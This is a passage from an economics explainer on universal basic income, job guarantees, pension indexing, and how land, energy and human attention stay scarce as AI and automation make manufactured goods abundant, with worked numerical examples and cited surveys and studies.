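*The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs* (Luduvice, 2024) models replacing the US income security system with a UBI and adjusting a tax on spending to balance the budget. If the UBI costs no more than the programmes it replaces, output and employment rise and inequality falls. If it pays $1,000 a month, the spending tax must rise substantially, and output and employment fall.

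In a 2021 version of the model, Luduvice found that the large UBI made people better off overall during the transition, even though output fell, while the one that cost no more than existing programmes made them worse off. Daruich and Fernández reach the opposite conclusion about welfare, so the case for a UBI in today's economy depends heavily on how a model treats saving, risk and children.

### When there are too few jobs

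The trials and these models mostly describe economies in which people who want to work can usually find a job, so output is lost when they work less. A 10% fall in work lowers output by about 6% when wages are 60% of output, but by only about 1% when wages are 10%. Dynan and colleagues similarly argue that if there were permanently too few jobs, governments might not mind much if some people stopped looking for one.

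The loss that Daruich and Fernández find might shrink too. Parents would have less to gain by investing in their children's skills if machines had made those skills nearly worthless, with or without a UBI. But if a few well-paid jobs still needed people, discouraging education could do more harm than it does now.

Daruich and Fernández model automation as a higher risk of being out of work. This accounts for lost jobs but not for the extra output or the shift of income to owners, both of which make a UBI easier to pay for. None of these trials has followed people who expected to live on a payment for the rest of their lives, among neighbours doing the same. Such people might use their time well or badly, and the money might buy less than in a trial if everyone bid for the same scarce homes.

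### Should people have to work for the payment?

A government could require people to work in return for their payment, even if machines could do the work more cheaply. Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs studied when this makes sense. As Korinek and Lockwood describe the result, a work requirement is desirable only if work benefits people in ways that they themselves do not take into account.

Suppose an hour of someone's work is worth $3 to the economy, and they value an hour of free time at $5. Requiring them to work to receive a public income wastes $2 an hour. If work also kept them healthy and in touch with other people, and this was worth $4 an hour, working would be better. But if they already knew that, they would choose to work without being required to, so the requirement helps only people who underestimate what work does for them.

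People seem to get more than money from work. Dynan and colleagues cite an experiment by Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues in a refugee camp, where a job improved people's mental wellbeing more than cash alone. Two thirds of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a time without pay. These results are a good reason to offer people jobs but a weaker reason to require them to work, since most of these refugees saw the benefit of working.

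Some of the harm from unemployment also comes from social expectations. In Germany, long-term unemployed people become much more satisfied with life when they retire, although their days may hardly change. People who retire from a job stay about as satisfied as before. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, whose study Dynan and colleagues cite, think retirement helps the unemployed because nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. If most people lived on a UBI, being without work might carry less shame, but nobody knows how quickly attitudes would change.

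### Guaranteed jobs

Americans slightly prefer guaranteed jobs to a UBI. Dynan and colleagues report a 2025 survey of 12,000 people, who were asked to imagine an economy where robots and AI do almost all paid work but there are plenty of goods. As a way to make sure people had an income, 39% chose a public job for anyone who wanted one, and 31% chose a monthly payment to every adult. 6% wanted neither, and 24% were unsure. Younger people favoured jobs more strongly.

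In the same survey, 67% thought a future in which most people had no traditional job would be mostly bad. Kela's *Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* reports that 46% of people in Finland agreed or partly agreed that the country should introduce a basic income. The two surveys are hard to compare because the Finnish question did not offer jobs as an alternative.

A job guarantee would cost less than a UBI because it would pay only people who take the jobs. Ten million jobs at $40,000 would cost $400 billion a year in wages, about 8% of the cost of the $15,000 UBI. Supervisors, buildings and equipment would add to that. Job guarantees have a precedent in the 1930s, when two US programmes, the Civilian Conservation Corps and the Works Progress Administration, each employed about 3 million people in a labour force of about 50 million.

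Finding worthwhile work would be harder now than in the 1930s. Construction provided many of the jobs then, but Dynan and colleagues argue that it now needs more skilled workers and equipment. They suggest jobs caring for children and older people, because much of this work takes little training and many families cannot afford it. They also expect people to keep wanting human carers even when machines can do more of the work.

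A job guarantee does not help people who are too old or ill to work, and not everyone can be a good carer. In an economy where wages are 10% of output, it would also have to employ so many people that some of the jobs would exist only to justify the pay, which would make it close to a UBI with a work condition.

### What Anthropic's chief executive proposed

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years (Hogg, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*). *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) summarises his June 2026 essay on how governments should respond to AI.

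In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei treats a UBI as a last resort. He would first try to keep people in work, with training grants, wage insurance and tax incentives for companies that avoid layoffs. Under a US wage insurance programme that lapsed in 2022, workers aged 50 and over who had lost a job because of foreign trade could claim half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. Dynan and colleagues cite a study that found this insurance substantially increased employment and earnings in the short run.

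Amodei thinks that if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, a large part of the labour force would need long-term income support. The government could provide it through a UBI, paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains, or it could give people capital accounts.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, it recommends wage insurance, training and wider access to investment accounts. At about 10%, it prioritizes more generous unemployment insurance. It includes basic income only for unprecedented unemployment, along with public wealth funds and other ways of sharing company ownership, and Anthropic is less certain about what to do at that stage.

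Unemployment alone would be a poor trigger. If all 60 workers in the example economy kept their jobs at a third of the old pay, unemployment would not rise, but wages would fall from 60% of output to 10%. Anthropic also tells governments to watch wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income.

Neither document gives the size of the UBI or the tax rates. A tax on AI companies alone could not pay each American $15,000 today. A 3% tax on the $1.4 trillion of AI spending forecast for next year would give each American about $120, and taking all of it would give them about $4,100.

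## Why income still matters when most goods are abundant

A basic income, like a pension, would be pointless if machines made everything so cheaply that nobody needed money. Elon Musk is the best-known advocate of this view. "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," he said on a podcast in January 2026, according to *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Elon Musk, Worth More Than $900 Billion* (Terzo, 2026) reports that he repeated the claim on 29 October. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent agreed with him on television in July, according to *Bessent says Americans won't need retirement savings* (Raw Story, 2026).

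In April, Musk also called for a "universal high income", paid by federal cheque, as the best answer to unemployment caused by AI. If people need cheques, they still need money to buy some things, and the size of the cheque matters. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has long campaigned for a universal basic income, regards Musk's proposal as the same policy under another name (*What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*).

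eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes 'Universal High Income' to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* reports that when someone on X asked how everyone could afford a penthouse, Musk replied that "everyone can have a penthouse if they want". But a penthouse is the top flat of a building, so a tower of 100 flats has one. Robots could build a tower for every household, but they could not put all the towers beside the same park.

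### What machines cannot make more of

Land in general is plentiful. Trammell and Patel point out that $411,000, the price of a median American house, would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. People pay more for places near jobs, relatives, hospitals or the sea. Very rich people might bid up the price of the most beautiful beach in the world, but Trammell and Patel expect them to have no interest in ordinary houses around Kansas City.

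Energy, minerals and farmland are also limited, and machines need them as much as people do. Status goods, such as front-row seats at a concert hall, are scarce by definition, and the people with the highest incomes will get them however rich a city becomes.

Human attention may also stay scarce. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?*, an essay by the economist Alex Imas, argues that abundance changes which kind of scarcity matters but does not end scarcity. In a June 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they paid much more for a human-made print than for an AI-made one. With 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, while the price of the AI print did not change. Imas thinks buyers of the single human-made print were paying for a connection with the artist.

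Income may also matter for care. A pensioner might accept a robot that cleans the kitchen but want a person to explain a cancer diagnosis. If owners of capital want human company too, the pensioner has to bid against them for it.

### Ten times the goods on the same land

Suppose each person has $100 a week and spends 70% of it on manufactured goods and 30% on land. If a unit of goods and a week's use of a square metre of land each cost $1, the $100 buys 70 units of goods and the use of 30 square metres of land.

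Automation then raises the output of manufactured goods tenfold, to 700 units per person, while the amount of land stays the same. If each unit still costs $1, people spend $700 a week on goods. That is 70% of their income, so average income must be $1,000 a week. The other $300 rents the same 30 square metres, now at $10 per square metre. Measured in manufactured goods, land has become ten times as expensive.

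If everyone spends 30% of their income on land, a person with 1% of all income gets 1% of the land. A pensioner whose pension still buys only the old quantity of manufactured goods now has a tenth of the average income, and can afford 3 square metres of land, about the size of a double bed, instead of 30.

| What the pension follows | Weekly pension | Manufactured goods | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
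| Prices of manufactured goods | $100 | 70 units | 3 m² |
| A cost-of-living index that includes rents | $200 | 140 units | 6 m² |
| The cost of the original 70 units and 30 m² | $370 | 259 units | 11 m² |
| Average income | $1,000 | 700 units | 30 m² |

The last two columns assume that the pensioner still spends 70% on goods and 30% on land. Official price indexes, such as the one US Social Security uses, include rents. An index updated often to reflect what people buy would give a pension of about $200. In theory that would leave the pensioner as satisfied as before, because having twice as many goods would make up for having only a fifth as much land. In practice, 6 square metres is too little space to live in, however many goods the pensioner has.

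Only a pension that follows average income lets pensioners compete as well as before for land, carers and front-row seats. It also costs the same share of output as before. A cheaper compromise would tie $70 of the pension to the price of goods and pay tenants a housing supplement that follows rents. This would let pensioners stay where they live, at a cost of $370 a week, or 37% of average income.

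In the example economy, where output only doubles, a pension that follows prices falls from 9% of output to 4.5%. If people spent their money the same way as here, pensioners could afford half as much land as before. With a pension that follows wages, they could afford a sixth as much.

Pensioners who own their homes are much better off. Someone who owns 30 square metres pays no rent and could let half of it for $150 a week.

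### Will people get tired of manufactured goods?

The tenfold rise in rent depends on people continuing to spend 30% of their income on land. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, studies what happens when they don't. One parameter in the model measures how quickly the value of an extra unit of manufactured goods falls as people get more of them. When it is 1, spending shares stay constant, as in the example. Below 1, people keep finding uses for more goods, and above 1 they soon have enough. The next table applies the three values in Song's simulations to the example.

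| How quickly extra goods lose value | Rent per m² (was $1) | Share of income spent on land |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $4 | 15% |
| 1 | $10 | 30% |
| 1.8 | $63 | 73% |

Rent rises in every row, and if people tire of goods quickly, most of the economy's income goes to landowners. Song's model contains no data, so it cannot be used to judge which row is realistic.

Philip Trammell expects inventors to keep finding new things for people to buy. In the interview with Patel, he imagines a Mongolian economist of the distant past predicting that once automation gave everyone enough yurts, yogurt and horses, people would spend all their money on singers. Instead, people spent it on new inventions, and the share that goes to singers has stayed tiny. If that continues, land and human company will take a modest share of income.

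### Machines that compete with people for resources

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have described a harsher possibility, in which people lose out because machines need the same land and energy. Suppose 100 people work 100 hectares and produce 100 units of output, with half going to them as wages and half to the landowners as rent. Adding 300 robots that do exactly what a person does quadruples the number of workers on the same land but only doubles output.

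| | Before | With 300 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages of the 100 people | 50 | 25 |
| Income of the robots' owners | 0 | 75 |
| Income of the landowners | 50 | 100 |

People's wages halve because each worker, human or robot, now has a quarter as much land. More robots would cut wages further and make each hectare more valuable. In this kind of economy, land and other resources eventually limit growth, and their owners receive the gains.

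Competition of this sort could raise food prices. Suppose a wheat field rents for $300 a hectare, and a company that wants to cover it with solar panels for a data centre offers $3,000. If the farmer matches the offer and harvests 8 tonnes, each tonne costs about $340 more to grow. A tonne makes perhaps 1,500 loaves, so the price of a loaf rises by about 22 cents. Most people would hardly notice the increase, but someone whose wages had fallen by 90% might.

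Korinek and Stiglitz also apply the argument to housing. Rich owners could take the homes near a city's centre, while workers moved to the edge and spent more time travelling. Workers could then be worse off even if their wages bought as many manufactured goods as before.

They think governments can avoid this outcome by taxing land, which does not harm production. In the table, landowners gain 50 and workers lose 25. A tax that took half of the landowners' gain could restore the workers' income and leave everyone at least as well off as before the robots were introduced.

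### How large the scarce part of the economy is

Natural resources have so far received a small and stable share of income. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, add up what the world pays for energy, minerals, timber, crop land and pasture. The total is less than 5% of global income, and that share has shown no trend for half a century, although the world's population doubled in that time.

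If scarce things made up only 5% of people's spending in the two-good example, land would still become ten times as expensive. But a cost-of-living index would rise by 12% instead of doubling, so a pension tied to manufactured prices would lose little purchasing power.

Substitutes are one reason the share has stayed low. If a power station can buy solar electricity for 5 cents a unit, the owner of a gas field can't charge much more than that, even when gas is running out. Eden and Kuruc expect substitutes to replace fossil fuels, though the substitutes may be less productive. Minerals such as lithium are not used up, because the metal stays in the products and people can recover it.

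The 5% leaves out city land, the land pensioners are most likely to compete for. Trammell and Patel note that including it would make the share much higher. The 30% in the two-good example is too high, because much of the price of housing is the cost of the building, which robots could put up cheaply. City land might also lose value if people no longer had to live near a job.

The historical record is also a weak guide to an economy full of robots. For the past 50 years, a shortage of workers has limited how much land and energy the economy could use. Eden and Kuruc base their forecast on human populations staying close to past levels, but robots could be far more numerous. Trammell and Patel think that the resource share may stay low for a long time, but that it would presumably approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually covered the world.

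Growiec and colleagues expect chips and robots, not land, to be what limits growth. But owners of chips would not necessarily collect a lasting rent. In one of Song's simulations, the number of chips is fixed but each becomes more productive, while people want a fixed amount of what the chips produce. The chips' rent falls from 64 to almost nothing because computing soon exceeds what people need. The rent persists only if something, such as a shortage of power, keeps limiting how much the chips can produce.

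### New money, taxes and rents

Musk argues that the government could pay people a high income without causing inflation, because AI and robots would increase output faster than the government increased the supply of money. His reasoning follows a standard equation, MV = PQ, where M is the amount of money, V is how often each dollar changes hands in a year, P is the price level and Q is output.

Suppose $100 changes hands once a year and buys 100 loaves at $1 each. The government prints another $20 and gives it to pensioners. If bakers still make 100 loaves, the price rises to $1.20. If robots help them make 120, it stays at $1. Musk is right that printing money doesn't have to raise prices, but the amount the government can print without raising them depends on how fast output grows.

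A $15,000 basic income would cost a sixth of GDP each year. If the government printed the money to pay for it, and each dollar changed hands about once a year, the money supply would grow by a sixth every year. Output would have to grow by nearly 17% a year to keep prices steady. At that rate, the economy would be ten times as large after 15 years, which is the kind of growth Musk predicts. By comparison, US productivity grew by 2.4% over the past year.

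Widerquist calls Musk's prediction possible but naive, and doubts that a government could rely on it year after year. He thinks the government would at some point have to restrain richer people's spending, and that taxes are the best tool for this. He estimates that a UBI just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would cost 2.67% of GDP, down from over 9% half a century ago. That must be the net cost, since the full payments would cost several times as much.

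Stable prices on average would not protect tenants either. In the two-good example, the government could print enough money to keep the cost-of-living index constant while output rose tenfold. The price of manufactured goods would then halve, and rents would rise fivefold.

A transfer paid for by taxes moves purchasing power from one person to another without adding money. Whether it raises rents depends on what share of their income each person spends on land. Suppose tenants have $1,000 between them and spend 30% of it on land. Owners also have $1,000, including the rent on all the land, and spend 10% of it on land, so total spending on land is $400. If the government takes $200 from the owners and gives it to the tenants, spending on land rises to $444. Tenants pay $33 more for the land they already used, so about a sixth of the transfer ends up as rent.

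If owners had also spent 30% on land, rents would not have changed and tenants would have kept the full benefit. Song proves the general result that giving money to poorer people raises the price of a scarce good only if they spend more of it on that good than the people who paid the tax would have.

If the government had printed the $200, owners would not have cut their spending. People would have $2,200 to spend on the same things that $2,000 bought before, so prices would rise by about 10%. Higher prices would reduce what owners could buy, but they would also reduce what a pensioner could buy with bank savings or a pension fixed in dollars.

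Either way, rents rise less if landlords respond by building more homes on the same land, and robots should make building cheaper. If planning rules prevent building, more of the transfer would go to landowners, though a land tax could recover some of it.

### Owning part of what is scarce

Like Musk, Trammell and Patel accept that machines may do all the work, but they draw the opposite conclusion about saving. They advise anyone who cares about their future share of the economy to start accumulating capital as early as possible, because wages would no longer let people without capital catch up.

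Saving is also the safer choice for someone who does not know who is right. A person who saves $5,000 a year for 20 years at a 4% return ends up with about $149,000. If Musk is right, the saver has missed some purchases. If he is wrong, or right but ten years late, a person who saved nothing has to live on Social Security, which according to Terzo pays about $2,095 a month. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026) reports that seven financial and technology experts advised workers to keep planning for retirement.

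Dividing land equally would not necessarily help pensioners. Many have small pensions but own their homes, which makes up for the low income. Song simulates two extreme cases and uses the Gini coefficient to measure inequality in people's ability to afford scarce goods. When the people with the highest incomes also own the most land, equal land ownership cuts the coefficient from 0.23 to 0.12. When land ownership exactly offsets differences in income, equal land ownership raises the coefficient from zero to 0.12.

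### Giving the essentials away

Even if some things stay scarce, the essentials might become cheap enough to give to everyone. Suppose food, clothing, medicines and electricity now cost $10,000 per person a year, and automation cuts that cost by 90%. Supplying them free to every American would cost about $340 billion a year, a fifth of what Social Security pays out. Pensions would then matter less, since nobody would go hungry without one.

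The price of essentials falls as much as their cost only if companies compete. Suppose a monopolist spends $10 a month to serve each customer and charges $30, and loses customers at a steady rate as its price rises, with none left at $50. If automation cut its cost by 90%, to $1, its most profitable price would fall by only 15%, to $25.50. A government that bought from such a company would pay far more than the goods cost to make, unless it regulated the price or produced them itself.

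Cash can be more useful than free goods because someone who gets $1,000 can buy the food the government would have supplied, or something they need more. Song finds that cash leaves people at least as well off by their own judgement, unless they would neglect themselves or harm others. However, direct provision is the cheapest way to make sure everyone receives a minimum amount of a good such as food. With cash, some people would buy less than that, so the government would have to pay out more to make sure everyone bought enough.

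The government cannot give everyone a flat by the sea. If it makes scarce things free, it has to choose who gets them, for example by waiting list, lottery or points. Suppose a seaside town has 1,000 public flats and gives each pensioner 100 points a year. Pensioners can spend the points only on weeks in the flats and cannot sell them. Each can get the same amount of time there, whatever their income. But a pensioner who dislikes the sea cannot exchange the points for a better hearing aid, and one whose grandchildren live in the town cannot buy extra weeks. Song shows that equal points give the best total result only if everyone values the scarce good equally.

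Someone also has to pay for free essentials. Robots that bake bread have owners, so a government that provides free bread has to tax those owners, buy the bread from them, or own some of the robots itself.
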